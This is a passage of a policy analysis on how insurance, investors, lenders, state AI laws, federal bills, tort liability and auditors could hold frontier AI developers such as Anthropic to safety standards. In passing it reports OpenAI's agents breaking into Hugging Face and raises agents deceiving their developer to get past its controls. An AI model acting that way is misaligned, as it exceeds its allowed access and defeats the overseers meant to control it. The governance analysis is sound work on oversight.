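They could not stop the release themselves, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. It is also unclear whether such a decision must go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, said he did not think he had seen an "explicit mandate" for that (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

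Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That may understate its value, since a director needn't be an AI researcher to insist on an outside test. The trust's independence is a bigger concern. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who now appoint their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust agreement was not public in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The arrangement seems to protect the trust better against a hostile investor than against the people it is supposed to oversee.

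OpenAI's history suggests that a board's legal powers may not be enough to enforce its decisions. Its board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but reversed the decision within days after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). An independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. A board that fired a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model could face the same revolt.

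### Insurance for directors

Almost every listed company buys directors' and officers' insurance, which covers lawsuits against its managers and often shareholders' claims against the company. Even BP, which refused most other cover, bought some for its directors. If Anthropic hid a safety failure from investors, the insurer that sold it this cover might have to pay part of their claim, so that insurer has a reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models.

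For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and corporate risk managers about directors' and officers' liability insurance. They report that insurers did not monitor companies' governance while a policy was in force and did little to control legal costs after a claim. Baker and Griffith think the most likely explanation is that managers use shareholders' money to buy the policy for their own protection. Such managers would not want an insurer that interferes. The interviews are old and did not concern AI, but a frontier developer's managers would have the same motive.

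Anthropic's directors' insurance is becoming more expensive. Companies usually pay more for this insurance once public shareholders can sue over a falling share price, so the increase may not reflect any judgment about Anthropic's models. Even a premium of $100 million a year would put little pressure on the company.

### What lenders and landlords require

A lender has more reason than a shareholder to worry about disasters, because it gets no share of the profits if a risky venture succeeds. Lenders who finance data centres normally require insurance, which typically covers damage to the building and equipment, income lost while the site is shut down, and injuries to people there. Landlords ask their tenants for proof of similar insurance.

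None of this concerns what a model does. For example, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they did not damage the building that housed their computers. A landlord worried about injuries on the site could also accept a liability policy that excludes generative AI claims.

Anthropic's landlords and suppliers stand to lose a lot if it fails. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. According to Zinner, suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. The chipmaker AMD, for example, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD's chips reached milestones for delivery and use. Such a contract rewards Anthropic for expanding on schedule, even if its safety tests fall behind.

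Fixed payments also make it more expensive to delay a model out of caution. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after September 30, or about $5.9 billion a month. Its existing models would keep earning money during a delay, but it would still be paying for the capacity it had ordered for the next model.

No known loan, investment or cloud contract makes money or computing power conditional on a model's safety tests, though one could exist, since companies keep many of these contracts private. The clearest published condition of this kind came from a public official, California's attorney general, in a memorandum OpenAI signed when it restructured in October 2025. The memorandum lets OpenAI's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or a stand-in otherwise decides whether a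 model is safe enough.

Outside insurers may be losing influence even over data centre buildings. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth*, reports that owners are turning to captives, which are insurers they own themselves, because the largest data centres exceed anything traditional insurers have covered. Many also stand on cheap land exposed to tornadoes, floods or drought. Michael Serricchio of the broker Marsh expects captives to take on construction, property and liability risks, though Marsh has an interest in the trend because it advises companies on captives. Captives in all industries now collect about $240 billion in premiums a year, almost a fifth more than two years ago, but the figure for data centres alone is unknown. A lender could still insist on an outside insurer, but a fronting insurer, which issues the policy and passes most of the risk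 to the captive, might satisfy that demand.

### Whether investors want more safety

Investors may even make developers less careful, because they pay for growth and a delay gives rivals time to take customers. The usual reply is that investors should want to prevent a disaster because it would destroy their investment. Both arguments can be true, depending on what else the investor owns.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model early would add $100 billion to Anthropic's value but also create an added 1 percent chance of a disaster. The disaster would make Anthropic worthless and do $20 trillion of damage to everyone else, half of it to other listed companies. Anthropic's shareholders would gain $100 billion and lose an expected $15 billion on their shares, so they would favour the early release. The total expected loss, including the damage to others, would be $215 billion.

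A fund that owned 1 percent of every listed company would gain $1 billion from the release and lose an expected $1.15 billion, so it would prefer to wait. Its gain would be smaller if Anthropic won customers from other companies the fund owned. But such a fund can't outvote the founders, who have far more of their wealth in Anthropic than in the companies the release could harm.

Safety commitments face threats other than pressure from investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, implied that the company would temporarily halt training if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders.

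## Laws that require audits or impose liability

A company can drop a voluntary safety commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Three American states now require the largest developers to publish safety plans. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. An insurer would want to know whether a customer was following its plan, but only Illinois requires developers to hire an outsider to check.

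### What the three states require

All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such laws usually require developers to assess their models' risks, publish reports on them, explain how they manage the dangers, and report serious incidents to the authorities, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines for incident reports in California and New York. Neither state requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

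| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Duty to insure or prove ability to pay | No | No | No |

None of these states requires a company that trains a frontier model to show that it could pay for an accident. Illinois requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops or runs a frontier model there, but the statement covers the company's offices, owners and contacts, not its assets or insurance. By contrast, Texas requires an oil driller to post a bond before it operates a well.

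The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

### The audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to write a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, and how it reviews a decision to release a model or use it widely inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. To meet the definition, the incident must also involve the model helping someone make a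 weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

From 2028, the developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may ban note-taking.

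The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe or the framework is strict enough. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little in it.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. This is an improvement on cyber insurance, where lawyers often prevent investigators from writing a report at all. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. A bad audit could increase that exposure. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the act, but the act leaves victims' other legal rights intact, and courts often treat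 the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of its $500 million annual revenue. Anthropic earned $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying the fine, although its customers might object. The act does not let the state stop a release after a bad audit.

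The act's definition of a reportable incident also leaves out many near misses. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report a similar event only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which could reveal some near misses.

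### The federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a law like these. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

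The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, now sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the licensing of nuclear reactors. Both bills rely on private organisations to evaluate developers.

The SAFE AI Act goes further, but it is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities, and require humans to oversee AI research. An insurer could put similar conditions in a policy, but a rich developer could decline to buy it.

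*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties. If these were as small as the states' fines, they would matter much less than the power to block a model.

### Liability for harm to strangers

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

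People harmed by AI can already sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and damages millions of machines. The developer could be liable, but the victims would have to show that it had not taken reasonable care and that its conduct caused their losses, and a court might decide that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

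Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of breaking into a hospital's network and doing $500 million of damage, and the hospital has a one in four chance of proving the developer negligent. The developer's expected liability is $1.25 million a year. If a law made the developer pay regardless of care, and the hospital could always trace the attack to the model, that figure would be $5 million. A safeguard that cost $3 million a year and removed the risk would then save the developer money.

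Demand for insurance would change less evenly. Anthropic earned $500 million in less than six days in the first half of 2026, so it could still pay such a claim itself. A start-up worth $50 million could lose no more than that, so its expected bill would be at most $500,000 a year. It would not buy the safeguard or, in Shavell's model, the insurance. The new buyers would more likely be developers worth a few billion dollars, which could pay the claim but might have to sell assets or cancel research to do so. Customers might also ask small developers to prove they have more insurance.

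Insurers might exclude the new liability, as they have begun to exclude generative AI. Or they might find it easier to price, because they would no longer have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable care. Liability for harm to third parties would also not be limited by the contracts in which developers cap what they owe deployers, since third parties such as a hospital did not sign them. But developers could require deployers to reimburse them, and deployers would then need more insurance.

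The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the growth of software to "a dramatic halt". It points out that rocket launches, phone towers and internet services all have waivers from ordinary liability. This argument is stronger against holding developers liable for every bad answer than against holding them liable when their models attack third parties. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more about developers that couldn't pay damages, and about courts that can take years or decades to reach a final judgment.

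### Anthropic's position

In late November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and a more careful pace of development. These principles concern what developers do before an accident and don't address who pays afterwards. In the insurance press, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggested that Anthropic's position on liability might matter most to insurers.

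Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In October, after the draft was published, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the threshold did not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms.

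By that account, Anthropic was not asking for immunity, but its draft also did not create the kind of liability in the SAFE AI Act. Victims would still mostly have to prove negligence in state courts, and developers would have about as much reason to buy insurance as they do now. Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Cimino replied to critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that parts of it could be improved.

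### Inspectors whom developers choose

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to check how developers manage risk. The idea comes partly from the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls such arrangements "regulatory markets". Supporters argue that officials know less about frontier models than the companies do, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. The government could instead specify the outcomes it wants and let competing private experts work out how to test for them.

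Weil objects in AI Frontiers that developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, so one that refused to certify a developer could lose that developer's business to a more lenient rival. The problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as a failed California bill proposed, because the developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate. Under Connecticut's more cautious pilot scheme, certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

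The Illinois audit has the same weakness. An auditor who charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years could lose $20 million by annoying the developer. Banning payment by results does not stop the developer from replacing the auditor the next year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a similar ban in Anthropic's draft bill. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

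One reply from defenders of verification, according to Weil, is that the government can revoke the licence of any organisation that is too lenient. Weil answers that officials would need the same expertise that private experts were hired to supply. That is too pessimistic, because officials could repeat a small sample of the tests, which takes fewer experts than doing them all. They would learn less from accidents, which might reveal a bad inspector only after a disaster.

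The other reply is that Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that certifies the safety of electrical goods and other products, is respected even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when buildings burned. Weil thinks having manufacturers pay works today because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might hurt, so they want an honest test. But a model that attacks another company hurts neither its developer nor its user, so they have less reason to want one.

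Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer inspecting them loses money if it overlooks a danger. The insurer could hire the same specialists, and the government would only have to set the amount of cover and check that the insurer could pay. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes the insurer would have little more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones, and the government would still oversee the risks that premiums did not reflect.

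Even for smaller accidents, an insurer's financial stake may not be enough to get a developer to fix faults. Suppose an insurer charges $200 million a year for a $2 billion policy, the premium rate that Trout expects, and finds a fault that raises the chance of a full claim from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Its expected losses rise by $18 million a year. It can add this to the premium, but Anthropic earned that much in about five hours, so the increase might not persuade a developer to fix the fault. If the insurer instead refuses to renew until the fault is fixed, it may lose the whole $200 million to a rival that inspected the developer less carefully. A mutual that covered every developer would not face that risk.

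The table compares the routes, including liability without any inspection before an accident.

| Route | Who inspects | Who pays the inspector | What follows a bad finding | What a mistaken inspector loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | A private auditor | The developer | A published report and perhaps a fine | Reputation |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed private organisation | The developer | The government may block the model | Its licence, if officials notice |
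| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The government | The government may block the model | No money |
| Liability alone | Each side's experts, after the harm | Each side | Damages, up to what the developer can pay | Reputation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer or testers it hires | The developer, through its premium | A higher price, new conditions or refusal | Claims, up to the policy limit |

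Government evaluators would lose no money by missing a fault, but they would not depend on the developer for their next contract, though they might still hope to work for it later. Legislators could also keep private auditors but have a public agency choose them. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and it could pay auditors from a similar fee. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government rather than the companies.

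Developers will probably face some outside inspection before any of these laws requires it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the Act's other measures would not begin for 18 months.
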